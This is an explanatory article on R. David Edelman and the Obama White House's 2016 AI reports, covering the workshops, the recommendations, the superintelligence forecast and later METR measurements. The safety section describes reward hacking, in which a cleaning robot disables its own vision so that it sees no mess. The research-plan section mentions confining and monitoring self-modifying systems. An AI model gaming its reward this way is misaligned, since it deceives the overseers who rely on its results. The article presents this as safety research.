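# R. David Edelman and the Obama White House's 2016 artificial intelligence reports

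## The 2016 workshops and Edelman's part in the work

Between May and July 2016, the White House under President Barack Obama held five public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI) with universities and scientific associations, and over the summer it collected written comments. Two National Science and Technology Council reports came out on October 12. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the main report) surveyed the technology and advised federal agencies on how to respond to it. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the research plan) set priorities for federally funded research. A third report, on automation and the economy (the December report), followed on December 20.

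The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led this work. The National Economic Council (NEC), which coordinates economic policy in the White House, co-hosted two of the workshops. R. David Edelman was connected with the initiative through his job at the NEC, where he was special assistant to the president for economic and technology policy.

The pace of AI research was a major reason for the timing of the workshops. According to the main report, the best system's error rate on a well-known image-recognition test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people, and the speed of this progress surprised experts. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, gave the government's reasons in May 2016. He wrote that AI was still confined to narrow tasks but was already entering medicine, education and transport, and that it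 raised questions about jobs, safety and regulation that involved many agencies.

Edelman came to technology policy from diplomacy. According to his official White House biography, *R. David Edelman*, he studied history at Yale and international relations at Oxford. At the State Department he worked as an analyst of Northeast Asia and as a policy adviser on cyber affairs, and in the second job he led negotiations on internet issues at the United Nations. From 2010 to 2012 he was the first director for international cyber policy at the National Security Council. In 2012 he became senior adviser for internet, innovation and privacy at both the NEC and OSTP, the office that would later lead the AI initiative. He then took the special assistant's post, which he held until the administration ended in January 2017, and that March he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

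### How a report passed through the White House

A 1976 statute created OSTP, which advises the president on science and technology, including the science budget. John Holdren, its director in 2016, also chaired the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The NSTC works through five committees, each with subcommittees and working groups, and most of the members are agency staff.

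The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee) sat under the NSTC's Committee on Technology. Its charter ran from May 6, 2016 to July 31, 2017, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Garris, one of its co-chairs. Its tasks included advising the White House on federal AI efforts, coordinating the government's use of AI and publishing a plan for unclassified research. Its members included twenty departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and seven offices of the Executive Office of the President, one of which was the NEC.

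The AI subcommittee developed the main report between May and September 2016. The Committee on Technology then reviewed and concurred with it, and Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the covering letter. On June 15, the AI subcommittee directed the subcommittee responsible for networking and information technology research to write the research plan, and a task force of mostly agency scientists drafted it from June to September. Neither process gave the NEC its own drafting role. The NEC had one of the 27 seats on the AI subcommittee, and any contribution it made to the main report would have come through that seat or through informal exchange between White House offices.

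### The workshops and the call for comments

Felten announced the workshops on May 3 in a post reproduced in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). OSTP would co-host four events with academic and non-profit organisations, the NEC would join as a co-host for two of them, and the discussions would feed into a public report later in the year. Bender (2016), in *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group*, gave the four dates and cities, all of which match the final list. The final list adds only the event at Stanford University.

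| Date (2016) | City | Subject | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | AI, law and governance | OSTP, NEC, University of Washington |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | AI for social good | OSTP, Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | OSTP, Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | AI technology, safety and control | OSTP, Carnegie Mellon University |
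| July 7 | New York | Social and economic impacts of AI | OSTP, NEC, New York University |

The Stanford session was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a US government event on the campus that week, and Stanford News (2016) published the announcement only on June 20, three days before the session. Officials most likely added it to the series after the May post. In October, the research plan's drafters still gave the May post's count of four workshops, as does the AI Now Institute, the research group that grew out of the New York event.

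The Seattle workshop dealt with law and was held in a courtroom at the University of Washington's law school. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, gave an overview of the field, and two panels followed. The first discussed decisions that companies or public bodies make with the help of AI. The second took up more practical questions, such as when a government might be comfortable handing mail delivery to robots. Boyle (2016) reported in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW* that the room was full. Felten told the audience that the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI", according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016). Ryan Calo, the law professor who helped to organise the day, wanted the government to use its other tools, such as purchasing power and coordination among agencies. Several academics backed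 the idea of an "information fiduciary", under which people who collect large amounts of data and use AI would owe legal duties of good faith to those affected. A developer with such a duty might be held responsible for training a system on poor data.

The Washington workshop aimed to discuss AI systems already at work on social problems and others that might follow, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Wright, 2016). Speakers showed how image-recognition software could track whales and turtles, and how an algorithm could plan anti-poaching patrols. Others spoke about surgical care for the severely wounded and about traffic control. At Stanford, professors Russ Altman and Fei-Fei Li chaired the panel and Smith gave the government's keynote, according to a second Stanford News (2016) story from the day of the workshop. The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety and control,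 which Felten had singled out in Seattle as the challenge of keeping AI predictable as it becomes more capable.

Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the last workshop, in New York, which covered the questions closest to the NEC's own field. The May plan had five themes, but by July the organisers had dropped financial markets and kept inequality, labor, health care and ethics. A hundred invited experts met privately during the day, and the public attended in the evening. One speaker, GeekWire reported, was Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher who had found that Google's advertising system offered to look up arrest records when a user searched for a name that sounded Black. She said Google had declined to change the system and argued that elected officials, not the technology, should control the norms AI follows.

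More than 2,000 people attended the five public events in person, and the Washington livestream alone drew more than 3,500 viewers. The outside co-hosts also organised separate meetings or conference sessions alongside each workshop, and government staff attended those too. Public speaker lists therefore cover only some of the contact between the White House and the experts, and may not show any one official's full part in the work.

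People who could not attend could still submit comments. Felten told the Seattle audience that a request for information, a formal government call for public comment, was coming. OSTP published it in June, on the same topics as the workshops, and kept it open until July 22, two weeks after the New York event. OSTP received 161 responses and put them online on September 6. Both teams were still drafting when the comments came in. The main report summarizes commenters' views on regulation, and the research plan lists the request among its sources, along with a survey of agencies' AI spending.

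### Edelman in the 2016 record

The strongest evidence of Edelman's part in the work comes from the afternoon event in Seattle. The University of Washington listed him in advance as a speaker, with his White House title. Three days after the event, the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed him among those who had spoken. The lab co-hosted the event, so its account confirms that he spoke as planned. Both lists also include Camille Fischer, a policy adviser at the NEC, so Edelman was not its only representative.

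It is harder to establish what Edelman told the audience. Neither list assigns him to a panel or gives a topic. MIT Technology Review quoted Felten, Calo, Etzioni and several academics, and Boyle's shorter notice also relied on Felten for the government's view. Edelman appears in neither article. The place to look for his words is the video of the event that the lab posted.

Edelman's name does not appear in accounts of the New York event, though the NEC co-hosted it and his presence would have been natural. GeekWire named Felten and Jason Furman, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, who spoke on AI and the economy. Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America* includes remarks from Nicole Wong, Felten's predecessor, and Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council. Austin is also the White House official in Fast Forward Labs' *What We Liked at AINow* (2016), an account by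 three employees of the machine-learning company who attended. The evening included a 21-minute panel called "In Conversation with the White House, Past and Present", according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). The law school did not list the panelists, but Felten, Wong and Austin would fit the title. Edelman may have sat in the audience or joined the closed session during the day, but there is no positive evidence that he did either.

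The reports do not credit Edelman by name. The main report's front matter lists the AI subcommittee's officers, with Felten of OSTP and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology as co-chairs and Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser, as executive secretary. It lists the NEC as a member office without naming its representative, who could have been Edelman, Fischer or a colleague. Because the page names officers, Edelman's absence from it is weak evidence that he was not involved. In the acknowledgments, the NSTC thanks staff from OSTP, "other components of the Executive Office of the President" and the agencies without naming them, so an NEC official who commented on drafts, or even wrote a passage, would not be named.

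The research plan is more informative on this point because its credits are detailed. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, led the task force. The front matter lists its other members and thanks 17 others who helped write, edit or review the text. Neither Edelman nor anyone else from the NEC is among them, so it is reasonable to conclude that he had no substantial part in the research plan.

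Edelman's official White House biography lists his role as leading policy on the digital economy, including broadband competition and access, intellectual property in high technology, online privacy, technology trade and internet governance. It does not list AI. A later, unsigned online biography includes the unsourced statement that he led policy development on AI for the NEC. The two accounts may be compatible, because the official page is undated and may well predate the spring of 2016, when AI became a White House project. As the official in charge of digital-economy policy, Edelman was also the obvious candidate to lead the NEC's AI work, but this is an inference from his job description. Even if it is correct, he would have been the lead for only one participating office, while Felten and his colleagues at OSTP led the initiative.

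Edelman's documented contribution to the 2016 work is his appearance as a speaker in Seattle on behalf of the NEC, which co-hosted the Seattle and New York events and had a seat on the AI subcommittee. NEC staff also helped produce the Executive Office of the President's December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), but this does not establish that Edelman worked on it. It is unknown whether he helped choose the Seattle and New York topics, attended the subcommittee's meetings or marked up a draft of the main report. The documents to check would be the subcommittee's attendance records and the NEC's comments on the drafts.

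## The main report's recommendations and its view of long-term risk

The main report and its 23 numbered recommendations came out in the name of the National Science and Technology Council, whatever the NEC contributed to the drafts. Nineteen of the recommendations are addressed to federal bodies. The other four are addressed to institutions that might use AI for public benefit, the AI industry, schools and universities, and professional societies. None calls for Congress to pass a law on AI.

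| Subject | Numbers | Main addressees | What the NSTC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public uses and open data | 1–4 | Public and private institutions, federal agencies | Use of AI on social problems, release of government data, more expertise in agencies that lack it |
| Regulation | 5–9 | Regulators, chiefly the Department of Transportation | Senior technical experts in rule-making, shared safety data, evolving rules for vehicles and drones |
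| Monitoring and research | 10–13 | The AI subcommittee, industry, federal research funders | Reports on AI milestones at home and abroad, steady support for basic research |
| Workforce and economy | 14–15 | NSTC subcommittees, Executive Office of the President | A study of the AI workforce and a follow-on economic report |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Federal agencies, universities, professional societies | Evidence that AI systems work fairly, ethics teaching, a field of AI safety engineering |
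| International matters, cybersecurity and weapons | 20–23 | The US government as a whole | A strategy for international engagement and a single policy on autonomous weapons |

The report's advice on public uses of AI starts from agencies' uneven expertise. The National Institutes of Health had a research and development budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor had $14 million. The Labor Department could therefore do little to explore ideas such as the "digital tutor", software that imitates the exchanges between an expert and a novice. The Navy had tried one on recruits training as computer administrators, who frequently outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years' experience. The NSTC suggested that agencies look into creating their own versions of DARPA, the defense research agency that had sponsored the tutor.

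Recommendations 16 and 17 affect the public most directly. In Recommendation 16, the NSTC asked federal agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals to check, with evidence, that the systems are effective and fair. In Recommendation 17, it asked agencies whose grants pay for such systems in state and local government to review the grant terms, so that the products bought are transparent enough and supported by evidence. State and local bodies run most American courts and police forces, and in May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had published evidence of racial bias in a commercial risk score that some judges used. However, Recommendation 17 sets no minimum standard, so each agency decides how much transparency and evidence is enough.

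The main report uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain why developers' good intentions would not solve the problem. In the example, a company trains a model to detect false names. People who invent names often choose fanciful ones, so the model learns that a first name appearing only once in the data is more likely to be false. A small ethnic group with its own stock of first names will have more of these unique names, so the model will wrongly flag its members more often. This happens even if nobody intends it and the data represent the population accurately. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued at the Pittsburgh workshop that the best available protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and test for each.

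The NSTC asked the government to finish a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A 2012 Defense Department directive already required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, both before formal development and before fielding. In international talks, some countries wanted to discuss whether people would keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons. American negotiators considered the phrase undefined and insisted that existing humanitarian law applied to all weapons, autonomous or not.

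### Regulation through existing rules

The NSTC also started from existing law when it considered domestic regulation. It said an agency should first ask which risks AI adds to a product and which it reduces. If the product is already regulated, officials should check whether the existing rules deal with the risk, and adapt them if they do not. If a new requirement would raise costs or slow down a useful product, they should look for ways to lower the burden without harming safety or fair competition.

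The NSTC wrote in its summary of responses to OSTP's request for information that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time" and that the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient. The NSTC's own approach was similar, but it did not present the commenters' conclusion as its own finding. The commenters were self-selected, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public wanted.

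Self-driving cars show how the approach works. AI might reduce a large risk, since tens of thousands of people died on American roads each year and experts thought automated vehicles might someday prevent most of those deaths. Older and disabled people who cannot drive would also gain mobility.

The added risk came from rare situations. A skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, but a program that simply obeys traffic law would not. Machine learning is most reliable when the training data include a similar case, and data on rare cases are scarce. Human drivers also set a high standard, with about one fatality per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe. Airlines shared data on incidents and near misses, but carmakers had no comparable system.

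Existing law already covered much of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set safety standards for vehicles and could recall any that posed an unreasonable risk. In September 2016, the Department of Transportation issued a policy that built on these powers. It included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states. It also explained how the agency could interpret old rules flexibly or grant limited exemptions for testing unusual designs, and discussed new powers the agency might seek where adapting existing rules was not enough. Recommendation 7 was for the department to address the shortage of data by working with industry on data sharing, and Recommendation 9 was for it to keep developing the rules.

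The Federal Aviation Administration was taking a similar approach to drones. Its August 2016 rule allowed routine commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, at 400 feet or lower and within the operator's sight. The agency planned to relax these limits as it gained evidence of safe operation.

This was a sensible way to regulate cars and drones, because each had a regulator with technical staff and legal powers. It helps much less with a product that has no regulator. A general-purpose language model can give medical advice, write software and assist a cyberattack, so it affects the work of several agencies, but none of them is responsible for it. Senators were trying to fill this gap in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable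 steps against harm, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would regulate the model itself, whereas the 2016 approach regulated the car or aircraft that contained it.

### Safety outside the laboratory

AI experts at the 2016 workshops named safety and control as one of the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. The NSTC adopted the principle that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can justify confidence that it is safe and controllable, but none of the 23 recommendations makes this a requirement.

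The central difficulty was the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" in which a system meets objects and situations that its designers did not expect. For examples, the NSTC turned to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, and Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. Their paper follows an imaginary cleaning robot through five problems:

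- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and listing everything it must not disturb would be impractical.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover a mess with something it cannot see through.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw out a candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. Its owners cannot check every such decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
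- **Safe exploration.** Trying out different ways to mop is useful, but one experiment with a wet mop and an electrical outlet could be disastrous.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

The robot could fail in any of these ways without malice or superhuman intelligence. It might detect dirt better than any person and still lack the common sense to keep a mop away from an outlet. The NSTC noted that researchers were making only slow progress on such problems.

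The report's proposed remedy was to make AI a mature branch of engineering. Engineering fields typically begin as a craft that talented amateurs practise by intuition, then pass through a commercial stage guided by rules of thumb, and finally develop established theory and professional training. In 2016, AI was still partly a craft. Builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants already knew how to verify a design and make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In Recommendation 19, the report called for AI and safety professionals to develop a similar discipline for AI. The recommendation included no deadline or funding, although the research plan covered safety research separately.

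### The argument on superintelligence

In the main report, Narrow AI means a system that handles one specific area, such as a cleaning robot, and General AI means a future system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. Some people feared that a General AI could design a better successor, which would design a better one in turn, until machines were beyond human understanding or control. The NSTC's Committee on Technology concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". There is no basis for attributing this collective assessment to Edelman personally.

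The main report forecast that General AI was at least decades away, and its covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The report also said that, in the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. If both claims are true, officials can act without first deciding whether superintelligence is a real danger.

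The committee had good reasons for caution about early dates for General AI. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most placed General AI within the next 20 years. The best systems of 2016 were impressive at single tasks, but decades of work to extend such systems had brought little progress towards General AI.

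The main report also contains evidence against the covering letter's confident forecast that General AI was very unlikely by 2036. In one survey of AI researchers, half the respondents thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's forecast for only four years earlier. Another review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and this applies to sceptical forecasts as well as optimistic ones.

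The policy claim was strong in 2016 because work on reward hacking or oversight would make a cleaning robot safer and would also help with a far more capable system. Hiring technical experts into government would help too. Nobody knew what a General AI would look like, and rules written for the image classifiers of the day would probably not have suited it. The committee still wanted research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and in Recommendation 13 it asked for more basic, long-term AI research in general.

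Recommendations 10 to 12 would have provided a warning by having the AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report to senior officials, the government follow progress abroad, and industry disclose when milestones were near. Researchers at the workshops suggested several signs that General AI might be approaching. These included success at broader, less structured tasks, such as the full range of housecleaning, and a single method that could replace several specialized ones. Another was "transfer learning", with which, for example, a system trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

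### The forecast after ten years

By 2026, a single language model could translate, program and write poetry, so the examples of unified methods and transfer had largely come true. The gap between narrow and general systems, which the NSTC had called a "broad chasm", had narrowed much faster than the council expected.

The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The longest measured horizon then rose from about five hours in January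 2026 to about 12 hours by early March, though the 95 percent confidence interval for the March figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The trend is more certain than the exact time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

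A larger doubt is whether success on such tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google found. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models did better even here, rated "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

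This evidence does not show that General AI has arrived under the 2016 definition, which requires human-level ability across every cognitive task. The covering letter's 20-year period also runs until 2036. But "very unlikely" is no longer a defensible estimate for the ten years that remain, though a cautious reader could have accepted it on the evidence available in 2016.

The committee's doubts about runaway self-improvement have held up better. A footnote in the main report calls an explosive growth in intelligence far from certain and suggests that machines might improve gradually, even after they surpass people. In 2026 researchers could at least measure the start of self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models at Anthropic, the company Amodei now leads, were probably improving on well-specified tasks about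 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, but would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Experts disagree about what comes next. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expected full automation of AI research sooner than before, but considered an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". More AI labor may be of limited use if researchers run short of computing power for their experiments, and some new methods may work only at larger scales. The speed-up so far rules out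 the strictest version of this bottleneck, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

The METR assessment also bears out the NSTC's 2016 warning that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. At the time, the NSTC noted, most basic AI research came from academics and from companies that regularly published their findings. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even with this access, METR and Anthropic disagreed about warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The 2016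 advice to monitor milestones was sound, but the voluntary industry updates in Recommendation 12 would have been a weak basis for that monitoring.

### The policy claim in 2026

Amodei's recent proposals are a good test of whether fears about long-term risk affect policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement, which the committee described in 2016, is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through this stage safely.

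Some of this fits the 2016 claim. Risk assessments and outside testing would be worth having even if superintelligence were impossible, because they also protect against cyberattacks and other misuse of existing models. The speed limits do not fit it. They would delay the great benefits Amodei expects AI to bring in medicine and science, and a government that dismissed runaway self-improvement would have little reason to accept that delay. A government that took the danger seriously might accept it, so the two would adopt different policies.

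The committee's claim concerned what the government should do if the fears were justified, so refuting it for 2026 does not require proof that the danger is real, which proposals from the head of an AI company cannot supply. It is enough that a speed limit on self-improvement would be reasonable if the fears were justified and hard to defend otherwise. The proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected this to change once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Amodei, too, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

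The policy claim thus depended on the forecast. While General AI seemed decades away, preparing for it mostly meant building expertise and funding research, which the government had other reasons to do. The closer General AI seemed, the more preparing for it would differ from what the government had other reasons to do. The committee limited its conclusion to "current policy", which left room to change it later, but the NSTC did not specify which milestone should reopen the question or what the government should do then. It assigned the monitoring to the AI subcommittee, whose charter was due to expire in July 2017.

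## The research plan and the reception of the October reports

The research plan addressed which AI research the federal government should pay for, a narrower subject than the main report's. Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny's task force, which included members from NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and DARPA, drafted the plan. The AI subcommittee that commissioned it had told the task force to set clear priorities, concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund, and address the supply of AI researchers. The plan outlasted the subcommittee's charter, and the Trump administration updated it in 2019, keeping all seven of its strategies.

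### The case for public money

The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015. In the main report, the National Science and Technology Council gave a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. Total spending, including classified research, was probably higher in both years.

The two October reports justify this spending with the same economic argument. Basic research adds to knowledge that anyone can use, but the company that does it bears the whole cost and may wait decades for a return. Companies therefore do less of it than would be best for the country. The task force's examples included deep learning, the family of methods behind much of the recent progress in AI. Its foundations date from the 1960s, and it took more than 30 years of further research to become widely useful. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, reached the market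 faster. DARPA funded research on software assistants that learn from experience and encouraged the researchers to commercialize it. A company called Siri was formed in 2007 to do so, and Apple bought it in 2010.

The NSTC also cited economic studies suggesting that total spending on research and development was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth, and a calculation by the Council of Economic Advisers that even doubling or tripling research investment would benefit the country. These figures cover research in every field. For AI in particular, the NSTC relied on research agencies' reports that the field could make good use of a large increase in funding. Those agencies would presumably have managed much of the money.

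The argument looks weaker for general-purpose AI, which the task force listed among the subjects that needed long-term public support. By 2026, private companies such as Anthropic were developing the leading general-purpose models. The argument is stronger for fields with little to sell to consumers, such as criminal justice, public health and environmental protection, all of which the task force also named.

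The plan committed no money. The National Science and Technology Council set objectives for the executive branch and left each agency to pursue them within its own mission and budget. The plan closed with two recommendations. The first was for agencies to develop a shared framework for coordinating their AI research, after which "funding programs may need to be established". No interagency group specifically coordinated AI research in 2016, so the task force suggested creating one. The second was to study the AI research workforce, on which no official data existed. Recommendation 13 of the main report called for a steady increase in federal and private research spending but set no target.

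### The seven strategies

Strategy 1, long-term investment, covers nine research areas, from robotics and computer hardware to the theory of why machine learning works as well as it does. One is human-like learning. A master of the board game Go trains on only a few thousand games, while AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Se-dol in 2016, trained on so many that a person would need hundreds of years to play them.

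Strategy 2 concerns collaboration between people and AI, which can reduce errors when the two make different mistakes. In a 2016 competition to detect the spread of breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, the best AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a pathologist 3.5 percent. Combining their judgments reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. The result came from one pathologist and one set of images, but it illustrates the kind of improvement the task force hoped for. Most existing methods of collaboration worked only for a single task on a single platform, and the task force wanted general ones. It also wanted designs that would keep users from trusting a system too much or too little.

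Strategy 3 covers research on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and on ways to build systems that respect law and ethics. In one proposed design, a separate monitoring program assesses the main system's actions. The task force acknowledged that ethical principles vary between cultures and are often too vague to translate into precise software.

Strategy 4, on safety and security, includes work on explaining AI decisions, testing systems and protecting them from attackers, who might tamper with training data or wear a disguise that fools facial recognition. It also covers systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The task force asked for ways to check that such a system still pursued its designers' goals, to confine it during evaluation, to have it learn what its users value, and to give it values that provably resist its own modifications. The research plan includes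 this work even though the main report says fears of superintelligence should barely affect current policy.

The remaining strategies concern resources that many researchers would share. Strategy 5 called for public datasets and test environments, because progress would suffer if only the few organisations that already held valuable data could train and test AI. Strategy 6 called for standards and benchmarks. One model was the Text Retrieval Conference, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992 and which gave more than 250 groups a common basis for testing search methods. Agencies could encourage the use of AI standards by including them in purchasing requirements. Strategy 7 called for better information on the research workforce at a time when universities and companies were competing for scarce experts.

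### Approval, criticism and a neutral notice

Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), published two days after the reports, said the most important news for researchers was that there was no push for broad regulation. It added that the White House had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, also welcomed this restraint, but it complained in *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI* (2016) that the reports paid too little attention to entrepreneurs. It argued that AI was moving out of the universities and into the market, much as semiconductors had in the 1950s. Google had released TensorFlow, a toolkit that let hobbyists experiment with AI cheaply, and Microsoft had soon followed with its own. Computing had also become cheaper. Because businesses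 would decide how people came to use AI, the forum argued, the government could help by clearing away rules that held back new products of all kinds.

This was a fair criticism of the main report, but the forum overstated it by including the research plan. The task force explained under Strategy 5 how free software and rented computing let entrepreneurs build AI products without expensive hardware or much expertise. The forum also doubted that the country underinvests in basic research, because the AI pioneer John McCarthy had made a similar complaint in 1983. But the complaint's age doesn't show that it is wrong, and the forum itself acknowledged that the field had depended on federal money while few applications succeeded commercially.

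The forum, itself one of the commenters, made a smaller mistake about regulation by attributing to the administration the commenters' view that broad regulation would be inadvisable for now.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for transparency in algorithms, neither praised nor criticized the reports in its short notice *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). EPIC quoted the NSTC's call for AI systems to be open and understandable and mentioned its lawsuits over drones and autonomous vehicles.

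Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published a fuller assessment in the journal *AI & Society*. His *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017) recommended the main report to anyone who wanted a balanced account of the field. He also thought the NSTC was wise to set aside the idea that AI would overtake and displace people. He criticized the report for avoiding some of the harder issues or recommending that someone else consider them. It left the details of policy on jobs and autonomous weapons to later work. It mentioned privacy only in passing when it recommended collecting more data, and it did not discuss the personal data that Facebook and Google were gathering.

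Bundy's best example is that doctors, who take professional responsibility for their decisions, cannot simply accept a diagnosis from a machine that gives no reasons. The NSTC recognized that machine-learning systems are hard to explain, but Bundy objected that it did not discuss how to solve the problem. The research plan partly addresses this objection. The task force used the same medical example, asked for systems that can explain their results, and noted that some methods, such as decision trees, have explanations built in but are generally less accurate. However, this was a request for research and would not have helped a hospital choosing software in 2016.

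### Comparison with Europe and Britain

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the American reports with two parliamentary documents of the same year.

| Document | Proposed new body | Regulation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US main report | None to oversee AI as a whole | Adapt existing rules | A separate, detailed research plan |
| Draft report of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee | European Agency for Robotics and AI | Register smart robots; consider new liability rules and compulsory insurance | A call for significant funding |
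| Report of the UK House of Commons science committee | Standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute | Keep regulation light for now and develop principles through the commission | No research plan |

The comparison is inexact because the European draft dealt mainly with robots and left out AI without a physical body. Cath and colleagues praised the United States for consulting experts and the public and for having the only elaborate research strategy of the three. They objected to the main report's reliance on companies and existing rules, since self-regulation tends to favour industry's goals over other people's. They also asked who would have the authority to declare a dataset unbiased and how anyone would certify it. The NSTC had called for better data without settling either point. They thought the NSTC's support for ethics training was risky too, because governments could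 use such training to pass responsibility to companies and citizens.

They complained more broadly that none of the three documents set out a vision of a "good AI society". They suggested basing one on human dignity, though they conceded that many people consider dignity an empty concept. This proposal is less persuasive than their questions about data, which an agency could have acted on. They called the proposed British commission an excellent suggestion, and all five authors were affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, its proposed home.

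The American Action Forum and Cath and colleagues both cited Obama's remark to *Wired* magazine that early in a technology's development "a thousand flowers should bloom". The forum wanted more help for the companies developing the technology, while Cath and colleagues wanted the government to take more responsibility for the results. Writing in early 2017, Cath and colleagues also worried that the Trump administration lacked the interest and staff to carry out the recommendations, and that the research strategy might remain an aspiration.

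### The dispute over the first national strategy

The Trump administration kept the research plan and, in August 2018, directed a new Select Committee on AI to update it. A request for public comment followed in September. According to the National Science and Technology Council, which published the update in June 2019, none of the responses called for dropping any of the plan's strategies.

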